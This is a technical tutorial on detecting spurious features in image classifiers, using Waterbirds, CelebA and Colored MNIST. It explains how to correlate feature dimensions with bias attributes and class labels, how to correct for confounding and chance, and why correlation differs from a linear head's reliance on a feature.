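# Correlating learned feature dimensions with bias attributes and class labels to detect spurious features

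## Spurious features and the difference between encoding and use

In a neural network that classifies images, most of the layers turn the image into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns those numbers into a score for each category. If the training images contain a convenient cue, such as the water behind a seabird, some of the numbers may track the cue instead of the bird. To look for such numbers, one can correlate each number with the cue and with the category across many images, and flag those that correlate more strongly with the cue. This requires only labels for the cue and one pass of the images through the network. It is harder to tell from the correlations whether the classifier depends on the cue, because people use "biased model" to mean several different things.

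### Waterbirds and two other datasets

The standard example is Waterbirds, a collection of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled from two older datasets. They cut photographed birds out of their original scenes and pasted them onto pictures of ocean, lake or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the group sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Their text attaches the numbers to the groups in the opposite order, but Sagawa and colleagues state that the group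 of 56 is the waterbirds on land.)

The *class label*, written y, is the category the model has to predict, here waterbird or landbird. The background is the *bias attribute*, b: a property of the input that goes with the class label in the training data but should not decide the prediction. The *representation* is the vector of numbers that the network computes for an image at a given layer, usually the one just before the final classifier. Each coordinate of that vector is a *feature dimension*, or a neuron when it is the output of a single network unit. A ResNet-50, the network that most Waterbirds experiments use, has 2,048 of them in its second-to-last layer. The *classification head* is the final, usually linear, layer. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score it gives to class k, called a logit, as a weighted sum over the D feature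 dimensions φ₁(x) to φ_D(x) plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + c_k$$

The model predicts the class with the highest logit. A *core feature* encodes the information the task is about, such as the shape of a bird's bill or feet. A *spurious feature* encodes the bias attribute and predicts the label only while the attribute and the label are correlated.

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the class label and gender as the bias attribute. Only 1,387 of these photographs show blond men, so nearly all the blond people in the training set are women.

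Colored MNIST consists of tinted handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version, in which the label separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The ink is red or green and matches the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version that keeps all ten digits as classes and pairs them with colours.

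These datasets are simple on purpose, but Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) object in *Spawrious* that Colored MNIST resembles no real scene and that all three datasets link one attribute to one class. Their own benchmark of dog pictures also links groups of breeds to groups of landscapes. Two breeds appear equally often in desert and jungle, two others appear in two other landscapes, and the pairing reverses at test time. A label for "desert" alone would capture only part of such a link, which is a fair worry about any method that needs someone to name the bias attribute beforehand.

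### What counts as spurious

Researchers in this field mostly agree that the background in Waterbirds is spurious, but they disagree on why. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is non-causal, the product of coincidence or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded how 287 papers used the word and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers a correlation was called spurious because it would not carry over to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it was harmful, and in 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one of these reasons and some gave none.

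Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, which is a well-known version of the view that spurious means unstable. In their example, green pasture appears in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, so in their view a classifier should discard it.

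Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult and distinguish three degrees. A bird feeder is a *correlated* feature of the class "hummingbird" because it often appears with the bird but does not imply one. It becomes *spurious* when the classifier uses it as a sign of the class, and *harmful* when a feeder is enough to trigger the prediction in an image with no hummingbird. Lynch and colleagues adopt the same scheme. "Harmful" here means causing a wrong prediction, whereas the papers that Bell and Wang counted under harm often concerned social harm, as when a model uses gender to judge hair colour.

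The choice of definition affects what a correlation can show. On the instability view, the background in Waterbirds is spurious before any model is trained, and a dimension that encodes it is a spurious feature whether or not the classification head uses it. On the view of Neuhaus and colleagues, nothing is spurious until a classifier uses it, so a correlation with a feature dimension could never show by itself that the feature is spurious. Defining a spurious feature as one that predicts the class label only while the attribute and label are correlated fits the instability view. This definition leaves use as a separate question, which is an advantage when use is in dispute.

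Whether a feature is core or spurious also depends on the class, so human annotators in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) judge each feature relative to one class at a time. For instance, a feature that responds to flowers would be core for a flower class but spurious for a butterfly class.

### Worst-group accuracy and the balanced test set

Average accuracy can hide complete dependence on the background. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the picture contains water and "landbird" otherwise is right 95% of the time on images with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set. On a *balanced sample*, in which class label and bias attribute are statistically independent, it is right 50% of the time, and it is always wrong on waterbirds over land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each bird type equally between land and water backgrounds in their test set, which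 also supplies enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. For Colored MNIST, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) makes colour and digit independent by lowering the parameter that ties them together to 0.1, the rate at which ten colours would match ten digits by chance.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of class and bias attribute where the model does worst. With ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the training set, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data, so misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower it by little more than one percentage point. Arjovsky and colleagues went further and reversed the link between colour and label at test time. Their ordinarily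 trained network scored 87.4% on the two training settings and 17.1% on the reversed one. A classifier that used only colour would have scored 85% and 10%, so the network was close to a colour-only classifier.

A model can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on the spurious feature, because the worst group tends to be the rarest and the model may have seen few examples of it. Kirichenko and colleagues report rounded shares for the four groups in CelebA (44% dark-haired women, 41% dark-haired men, 14% blond women, 1% blond men). With these shares, a rule that labelled every woman blond and every man dark-haired would classify only 55% of the images correctly. Their model has an average accuracy of 94.8%, so gender can be at most one of the features it uses. Lynch and colleagues also point to earlier work in which balancing the classes alone removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds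 and CelebA.

Removing the cue is a more direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with uniform grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Without backgrounds, the groups differ only in bird type. The birds were unchanged, so the backgrounds must have caused most of the errors.

### Data, representation, prediction

The data may contain the correlation, the representation may encode the attribute, and the prediction may depend on that attribute. Confirming any one of these does not settle whether the others are true.

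Counting images can measure how strongly a bias attribute correlates with the class label in the training data, but Nam and colleagues showed that a strong correlation does not mean the model relies on the attribute. They trained a network to recognise digits in Colored MNIST, with 99% of the training images following the pairing of digit and colour. Its accuracy on a balanced evaluation set was 50.34%, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased data. When they made colour the class label and digit the bias attribute, accuracy on the balanced set was 99.97%, although the correlation was equally strong. They argue that a network comes to rely on a bias attribute only when the attribute is easier to learn than the class label, and they call the bias "benign" when it does not reduce accuracy on the balanced set.

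A representation *encodes* a bias attribute if one can read the attribute from it. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover the attribute while the representation stays frozen. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes encoding from decodability. Under its definitions, a representation φ encodes an attribute M if their mutual information I(φ; M), a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only for independent quantities, exceeds some positive threshold. M is *decodable* if a readout from a stated family, such as linear readouts, recovers it to within a stated error. A probe may therefore fail because of the kind of probe chosen, even when the representation contains the information.

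*Reliance* means that the model's predictions change when the bias attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. In the notation of causal inference, a classifier f does not use M if the distribution of its output,

$$P(f(O)\mid do(M=m)),$$

stays the same whatever the value m. Here O is the input and *do* marks that someone sets the value of M and does not merely observe it. Waterbirds allows exactly this operation: paste the same bird onto another background and run the classifier again. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves that decodability does not imply use by constructing a case in which a readout recovers M from the representation while the classifier's output depends only on another variable, Z. A Waterbirds model would fit this pattern if one dimension followed the water perfectly and the head gave that dimension a weight of zero.

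Real networks can come close to the constructed case. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained in the ordinary way on the skewed Waterbirds data and replaced its head with a new linear one, fitted on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The new head removed most of the errors that came from the background. Because the representation did not change, neither did the correlation between any feature dimension and the background, so no statistic computed from the representation alone can detect the difference between the two networks.

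The gap between encoding and use also appears in models with good worst-group accuracy. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) examined a CelebA model trained with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The model reached 86.3% accuracy in the worst group, yet a probe could still predict gender from its representation with 92.5% accuracy. When they trained a new head on the same representation using the ordinary, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about what ordinary training gives, so a new head could exploit the gender information. Deng and colleagues correctly add that neither the probe's accuracy nor the new head's shows whether the original head uses gender.

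The representation is still relevant. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) found that worst-group accuracy correlates with how far a model's representation depends on the class label rather than the spurious attribute, and illustrated this with ordinarily trained networks on increasingly strongly coloured versions of Colored MNIST. When the classification head is trained on the same biased data as the representation, encoding is therefore a reasonable first hint that the model relies on the attribute, but a weaker hint that performance suffers. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a shape classifier also organised its representation by the shape's position, the bias attribute, at a level of bias that had improved its accuracy on a fair test set. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports parts of a vision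 model that alter its predictions although probes recover little information from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that researchers should remove or change the information and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

### The diagnostic

For each feature dimension, the correlation diagnostic computes a *class correlation* and a *bias correlation* over a sample of images with known class label y and bias attribute b. These are the dimension's Pearson correlations (a measure of straight-line association between −1 and 1) with y and with b. Practitioners treat a high bias correlation together with a low class correlation as a warning that the dimension encodes the background rather than the bird. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports bias correlations for concepts extracted from the network instead of raw dimensions. On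 Waterbirds, the concepts it had identified as biased correlated strongly with the background. On CelebA, nearly all such associations were statistically significant, but no concept had a correlation above 0.4. The diagnostic directly measures only encoding that appears as a straight-line relation in single dimensions. It gives no direct evidence of reliance, because the calculation uses neither the head's weights nor the model's predictions.

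## Computing the correlations: choice of data, confounding and chance

Running the correlation diagnostic takes five steps:

1. Freeze the network and switch off anything random in it, so that the same image always gives the same representation.
2. Choose images that the network did not see in training.
3. Pass the images through the network and store the representations. For n images and D feature dimensions this gives a table with n rows and D columns.
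4. Correlate each column with the class label y and with the bias attribute b.
5. Plot every dimension as a point, with the size of its class correlation on the horizontal axis and the size of its bias correlation on the vertical axis.

Points close to the vertical axis are candidates for spurious features, and those close to the horizontal axis are candidates for core features. Points near the diagonal are ambiguous. The plot ignores the sign of the correlations because a dimension that falls when water appears carries as much information about the water as one that rises. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses absolute values for the same reason.

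Held-out images matter because networks memorise their training images. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group, but their accuracy on that group's test images was far lower. A network's representations of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land may therefore reflect those particular photographs more than what it would compute for a new one. The diagnostic depends on these rare images more than on any others, because they separate the effect of the bird from that of the background.

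In a network like ResNet-50, each dimension of the second-to-last layer is an average over all positions in the image, so it mixes features from the object with features from the background. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) averaged the features over the object and the background separately, in models that label images pixel by pixel. Probes easily predicted the bias attribute from the background average, as expected. When the attribute and the class were strongly correlated in training, a few components of the object average were enough to predict it too. A correlation between a whole-image average and the bias attribute could therefore come from either the object or the background.

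### The formula

Let φᵢⱼ be the value of dimension j for image i, and let aᵢ be the label of that image, either y or b. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r_j(a)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_{ij}-\bar\phi_j)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_{ij}-\bar\phi_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the n images. Shifting a variable or multiplying it by a positive number leaves r unchanged, so coding the background as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1 gives the same result. We can also compare r between dimensions with large and small values, although their effects on the prediction may differ greatly because the classification head weights them differently. If a dimension has the same value for every image, its correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. One should drop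 such dimensions and report how many there were.

When the attribute has two values, the formula reduces to the point-biserial correlation:

$$r_j(a)=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s_j}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here M₁ and M₀ are the dimension's averages over the images with and without the attribute, sⱼ is its standard deviation over all n images, and p is the share of images with the attribute. The correlation is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by a factor that grows as the two groups get closer in size.

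The scaling can distort comparisons. If a dimension's averages differ by 2 between the groups and its standard deviation within each group is 1, its correlation with the attribute is 0.71 when half the images have the attribute, 0.51 when a tenth do and 0.20 when a hundredth do. In a sample where half the birds are over water but only 23% are waterbirds (their share in the Waterbirds training set), a dimension that separated bird types and backgrounds by this same amount would have a class correlation of 0.64 and a bias correlation of 0.71. It would appear on the biased side of the diagonal only because waterbirds are rarer. Weighting the images so that all four groups count equally removes this distortion.

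Some researchers use the Spearman correlation, which replaces values with their ranks and so limits the influence of a few extreme activations. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) used both coefficients to correlate each input feature of graph data with a sensitive attribute, and masked the strongly correlated features more often during training.

### Several classes and whole layers

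When the classes are ten digits, correlating a dimension with the numbers 0 to 9 would be a mistake, because the Pearson formula would treat a 9 as "more" than a 3. One solution is to correlate the dimension with ten yes-or-no labels (is it a 0, is it a 1, and so on) and keep the largest result. Another is to use the correlation ratio, which is the square root of the share of the dimension's variance that lies between the class averages. For two classes, this equals the absolute Pearson correlation. The correlation ratio grows with the number of classes by chance alone. In a sample of 200 images, a dimension of pure noise has a typical ratio of about 0.07 for two classes and 0.21 for ten, so a ten-colour attribute will look more strongly encoded than a two-valued one unless the comparison accounts for this.

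*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a class-selectivity index instead. A neuron's index is the difference between its average activation on the class that activates it most and its average activation on the remaining classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A further factor lowers the index for neurons that fire for few members of that top class. Averaging over neurons gives a value for the layer, and replacing the class labels with bias labels gives a bias-selectivity index.

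The corresponding summary for correlations comes from Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, who define the selectivity of a layer as the mean absolute correlation of its D dimensions with an attribute:

$$S=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\lvert r_j\rvert$$

One study examined a detector of faked faces built on the vision part of Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that handles images and text. The attribute was the strength of an artefact, such as blur around the edge of the face, added to ten faces at eight levels. Every face, real or fake, appeared at every level, so the artefact's strength was independent of the class label. S was about 0.1 to 0.2 in the earliest of five layers and reached about 0.5 in the fourth for blurring and for geometric warping.

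S is never zero in practice, since even noise has some correlation with any attribute in a finite sample. For 80 independent images of pure noise, S would average about 0.09, so a value of 0.1 is close to chance. (The chance level in this experiment may be different, because the 80 images came from only ten faces.) S can also be low when a few dimensions encode an attribute strongly. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a single dimension that correlated perfectly with the background would add less than 0.0005 to S. Sahoo and Junkin also correlated the artefacts with the features, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a representation so that only a few features are active at a time. The mean absolute correlation was 0.117, yet a few hundred of the 16,384 latents exceeded 0.5. S is useful for comparing layers, but the plot of individual dimensions should accompany it.

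### A core feature that looks biased

The choice of sample can change the result completely. Suppose y and b each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and agree in 95% of images. Their correlation is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Consider three dimensions, each with its own independent noise of variance 1:

- z₁ = y + noise, a pure core feature
- z₂ = b + noise, a pure spurious feature
- z₃ = y + b + noise, a mixture of the two

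The variance of z₁ is 2 and its covariance with y is 1, so its class correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. Its covariance with b is 0.9, so its bias correlation is 0.64. For z₂, the two correlations are swapped. The variance of z₃ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 4.8 and its covariance with either label is 1.9, so both correlations are 1.9/√4.8, or 0.87. On a balanced sample, y and b are independent, so the variance of z₃ falls to 3 and its covariance with each label falls to 1.

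| Dimension | Training data: class | Training data: bias | Balanced sample: class | Balanced sample: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = y + noise | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0 |
| z₂ = b + noise | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| z₃ = y + b + noise | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On data with the training proportions, a dimension that responds only to the bird has a bias correlation of 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Ranking by bias correlation would also put the mixed dimension above the purely spurious one.

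The 0.64 follows from a general rule. If a dimension depends on the image only through a two-valued class label, its bias correlation equals its class correlation multiplied by the correlation between y and b. How misleading the bias correlation is therefore depends on the dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, the group sizes give a correlation of 0.87 between bird type and background, so a core feature correlates almost as strongly with the background as with the class. In CelebA, nearly all the blond people are women, but most of the women are not blond, so the correlation between being blond and being a woman is only about 0.3. A pure hair-colour dimension with a class correlation of 0.8 would have a bias correlation of about 0.24 in CelebA, compared with 0.69 for an equally good bird dimension in Waterbirds.

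The difference between the two correlations has the right sign for z₁ and z₂, but it is hard to rely on in a small sample. Images in which y and b agree contribute equally to both correlations in this example, so the difference comes entirely from the 5% in which they disagree, or about ten images in a sample of 200.

A dimension that depends on the bias can also have a low bias correlation on data with the training proportions. For z₄ = y − b + noise, the two signals nearly always cancel in the training data, where z₄ has a correlation of 0.09 with y and −0.09 with b. On a balanced sample, the correlations are 0.58 and −0.58.

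### Separating the class from the bias attribute

The most direct remedy is to compute the correlations on a balanced sample. The Waterbirds validation and test sets are already balanced. Sagawa and colleagues could balance them because they made the images themselves, but they point out that they could not produce more examples of the rare groups for their other datasets. For those datasets, one has to discard images from the common groups or give them less weight. Discarding can remove most of the data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* counts only 180 blond men in the CelebA test images, so a sample with four equal groups could have at most 720 images. Weighting keeps every image, but the result still depends heavily on the same 180.

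If a balanced sample is unavailable, one can correlate the dimension with b separately *within each class*. Bird type does not vary among waterbirds, so any correlation with the background within that class cannot come from the class label. In the example, even on training data, the within-class correlation with b is 0 for z₁, but 0.40 for both z₂ and z₃.

*Partial correlation* combines the classes into one number. It subtracts from the dimension and from b whatever a straight-line fit on y can predict, and correlates what remains:

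$$r_{zb\cdot y}=\frac{r_{zb}-r_{zy}\,r_{yb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{zy}^2)(1-r_{yb}^2)}}$$

For z₁ the numerator is 0.64 − 0.71 × 0.9, which rounds to zero. For z₂ and z₃ the result is again 0.40. With two classes, subtracting the straight-line fit is the same as subtracting each class's average, so partial correlation is a pooled version of the within-class correlation. The separate within-class correlations are still worth checking, because a dimension that rises with water behind waterbirds and falls with water behind landbirds could have a partial correlation near zero even though it encodes the background in both classes.

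The within-class bias correlation of both z₂ and z₃ is 0.40 on the training data but would be 0.71 on a balanced sample. The training value is lower because only 5% of the images in each class have the unusual background, and a correlation shrinks when one group is rare. A threshold chosen for balanced data will therefore miss spurious dimensions when applied to within-class correlations from skewed data.

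All of these remedies need images in which the class and the bias attribute disagree, which Nam and colleagues call bias-conflicting samples. Without them, two of the four groups are empty, and neither discarding nor weighting can fill them. Within each class b is constant, so the within-class correlation is undefined, as is the partial correlation, whose denominator is zero. Every dimension has the same correlation with y as with b, because the two labels are identical. Even when some bias-conflicting samples exist, a strong correlation r between y and b makes it hard to estimate precisely how a dimension responds to b with y held fixed. The variance of that estimate is larger than on a balanced sample of the same size by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about 5 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99.

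Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, face a related problem when they estimate an attribute's effect on the class label itself, and they too find the estimates prone to error when the correlation is high. They prove that one can recover the effect if the label depends only on the visible input and one can generate inputs with the attribute set to a chosen value. The same approach is possible here, since recolouring the digit or pasting the bird onto another background creates the missing groups.

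No remedy removes confounding by unlabelled attributes. In Waterbirds, a dimension that responds to the colour blue or to the vertical stems of a bamboo forest will correlate with the background label even on a perfectly balanced sample, and we cannot tell from the correlation which of these properties it responds to.

### Correlations that arise by chance

With 200 images, the sample correlation between the background and an unrelated dimension varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Its absolute value exceeds 0.14, the usual threshold for calling a single correlation significant, about 5% of the time. If none of the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 were related to the background, about 100 would therefore pass that threshold by chance. If the dimensions were also independent of each other, the largest of these correlations would typically be about 0.25 in absolute value.

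*The Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%, each of the 2,048 dimensions must be significant at 0.05/2,048, or about 0.000024. For 200 images, this raises the correlation threshold to about 0.29, or 0.30 when testing every dimension against both the class and the bias attribute. At these thresholds, the test will miss most real correlations of 0.2.

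The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged dimensions, rather than the probability of any false alarm. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k dimensions. If 200 of the 2,048 dimensions pass, the correlation threshold is about 0.20. This procedure is usually the better choice for listing dimensions to inspect more closely, since an occasional false entry does little harm.

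Both procedures start from p-values that one can obtain by shuffling. Keep the representations as they are, reassign the background labels to the images at random and recompute the correlations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* gives the p-value for B such repetitions as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where T_obs is the observed statistic (here the absolute correlation), T_b is its value in repetition b, and # counts the repetitions in which chance did at least as well. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so Bonferroni over 2,048 dimensions would need at least 40,959 shuffles. It is cheaper to record the largest absolute correlation in each shuffle and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold for all dimensions. This also allows for the fact that many dimensions of a network respond to similar things, which Bonferroni ignores.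 If y and b correlate in the sample, one should shuffle b only among images of the same class, or the test will flag pure core features like z₁.

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "significant" responses to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error with BERT, a language model, with all its learned weights replaced by random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its representations correlated, at the uncorrected 5% level, with whether the review was positive. Such weak correlations would probably not survive correction.

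A correlation can also be real without resulting from training. A further experiment in the paper used 1,000 sentences to train probes to read sentiment from each layer of the pretrained BERT. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 versions of the network with random weights. Shuffling labels tests whether a dimension encodes the background at all, and randomising weights tests whether the network had to learn to encode it. The difference matters for images, because a network with random weights would probably still pass on some information about how blue the picture is.

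With larger samples, chance correlations are less of a problem, but statistical significance is also less informative. With 5,000 images the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.06, and a dimension can pass it even if the background accounts for less than 1% of its variance. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, 98% of the concepts identified as biased were significantly associated with the bias attribute on the Waterbirds test images, but so were 79% of the other pairings of a concept with a bias attribute. The correlations differed much more clearly in size, with a mean absolute value among the significant pairs of 0.389 for the identified concepts and 0.154 for the others. On CelebA the means were 0.163 and 0.124, too close to help much in sorting individual concepts.

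A *bootstrap interval* shows how precisely a sample determines a correlation. To compute it, one draws n images with replacement from the sample of n, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is an approximate 95% interval. This takes little time because the network does not have to run again. For 200 images, a standard approximation gives an interval from 0.55 to 0.72 for a correlation of 0.64, and from 0.63 to 0.77 for a correlation of 0.71. The intervals for the two training-data correlations of z₁ therefore overlap, but this does not show that the correlations are equal. Because both come from the same images, one should bootstrap their difference directly. Resampling within each combination of class and background is sensible because it keeps the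 rare groups the same size. Where several images show the same object, as with the ten faces at eight levels of blur, one should resample the objects instead of the images.

Even a carefully computed confidence interval is too optimistic for a dimension chosen because its correlation was the highest of 2,048, since part of that correlation is due to chance and will not carry over to other images. Choosing dimensions on one half of the sample and measuring their correlations on the other half avoids this problem.

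## Why correlation differs from reliance in a linear classifier

A linear head only multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds up the results, so we can calculate how it uses each dimension. We cannot tell this from a correlation, even one measured without error on a balanced sample.

### How far the background moves the score

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two logits. Subtracting the landbird logit from the waterbird logit gives a score, and the model predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. Like each logit, the score is a weighted sum of the feature dimensions plus a constant c. The weight wⱼ of dimension j is its weight for "waterbird" minus its weight for "landbird", so a dimension with large but equal weights for both classes has no effect on the prediction.

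Now keep the class fixed and change the background. Average the score over waterbirds on water, average it over waterbirds on land, and subtract. The constant c disappears, leaving

$$\Delta=\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j\,\delta_j$$

where δⱼ is the average of dimension j over waterbirds on water minus its average over waterbirds on land. Δ measures reliance in units of the score, and one can calculate it for landbirds in the same way. If Δ were 2 for landbirds, and the same for every one of them, moving a landbird from land to water would change the prediction whenever its score on land was between −2 and 0.

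The difference between group averages equals the effect of the background only if the two groups of birds are otherwise alike. In Waterbirds, pasting each bird onto both backgrounds guarantees this. In CelebA, blond men and blond women may also differ in age or make-up, and Δ would include the effect of those differences. Because Δ is an average, opposite effects can also cancel. If water raised the scores of half the waterbirds and lowered the scores of the other half by the same amount, Δ would be zero even though every score depended on the background.

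To see where the correlation comes in, apply the point-biserial formula within one class. Let sⱼ be the standard deviation of dimension j within the class, rⱼ its within-class correlation with the background, and q the share of the class's images that show water. Then δⱼ = rⱼsⱼ/√(q(1 − q)), and so

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j\,s_j\,r_j$$

Each dimension contributes its weight times its spread times its correlation. The diagnostic reports only the correlation. On a balanced sample the factor in front of the sum is 2, and three made-up dimensions might look like this:

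| Dimension | Correlation r | Spread s | Weight w | Contribution to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A ranks first by correlation and C ranks last. But A has no effect on the score, and C moves it twice as far as B does, in the opposite direction.

A head trained on skewed data would rarely leave a dimension like A unused. If A depends on the image only through the background, and the background correlates with the class at 0.9, A's correlation with the class in the training data is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so A is useful for reducing the training error. A would be useless as a predictor on balanced data, and a head refitted on such data, like the one Kirichenko and colleagues trained, could give it a weight close to zero, or exactly zero if training penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

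Within a class, the correlation between the score itself and the background does follow Δ. It equals Δ√(q(1 − q)) divided by the standard deviation of the score, so it is zero exactly when Δ is zero. It requires no more data than the diagnostic and is worth reporting alongside the plot, although it does not show which dimensions are responsible.

### Dimensions that cancel the background

Suppose the class y and the background b each take the values +1 and −1, and a representation has two dimensions, z₁ = y + b and z₂ = b. The head computes z₁ − z₂, which equals y, so it is always right. On a balanced sample, z₂ correlates perfectly with the background and not at all with the class, so the diagnostic would flag it as a purely spurious feature. Yet the output does not depend on the background. Changing b from −1 to +1 raises both dimensions by 2, and the changes cancel because the weights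 are 1 and −1.

Deleting z₂ would make the model worse. The output would become y + b, which is zero for every bird on its unusual background. If the model guessed in those cases, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75% on a balanced sample, and to 50% in the worst group. On data with the training proportions, accuracy would still be 97.5%, so the drop would be easy to miss.

A *suppressor* is a variable, like z₂, that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing unwanted signal from another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that is given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more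 accurately. A clinician who sees that the model uses sex might wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

Whether a dimension acts as a suppressor depends on the head. With independent noise of variance 1 added to z₁ and z₂, a least-squares fit on data in which class and background agree in 95% of images gives the head 0.35z₁ + 0.12z₂. The weight on z₂ is positive because the background helps predict the class in these data. Switching the background changes the score by 0.93, while switching the bird changes it by only 0.70. Fitting on a balanced sample instead gives 0.40z₁ − 0.20z₂. The head now subtracts z₂, and switching the background changes the score by 0.40, while switching the bird changes it by 0.80. This may partly explain why retraining the last layer on balanced data improves worst-group accuracy so much, since the new head can not only ignore spurious dimensions but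 also use them to remove spurious information from mixed ones.

### From weights to activation patterns

The weights of a linear model are therefore a poor guide to what its features encode. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues proposed converting them into *activation patterns*, which describe how the features vary with the model's output. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write the conversion as

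$$A=\Sigma_{x}\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

W contains the weights, with one column per output. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σ_ŝ that of the outputs. For a single output f, the entry for dimension j is

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the noiseless example, on a balanced sample, z₁ has variance 2, z₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. With weights (1, −1), the pattern is (2 − 1, 1 − 1), or (1, 0), so the suppressor, z₂, has a pattern value of zero. On data with the training proportions, the same calculation gives (1.9, 0.9), because the background predicts the class there and z₂ is therefore correlated with the target. Both the pattern and the diagnostic require a balanced sample to separate the bird from its background.

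Wilming, Budding and colleagues compared the activation pattern with other ways of scoring feature importance. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers and measured how well each method ranked the class-related pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, the activation pattern scored close to 1. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature is shuffled, stayed around 0.6, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. Some methods rated the corner with only the distractor above the corner with only the signal.

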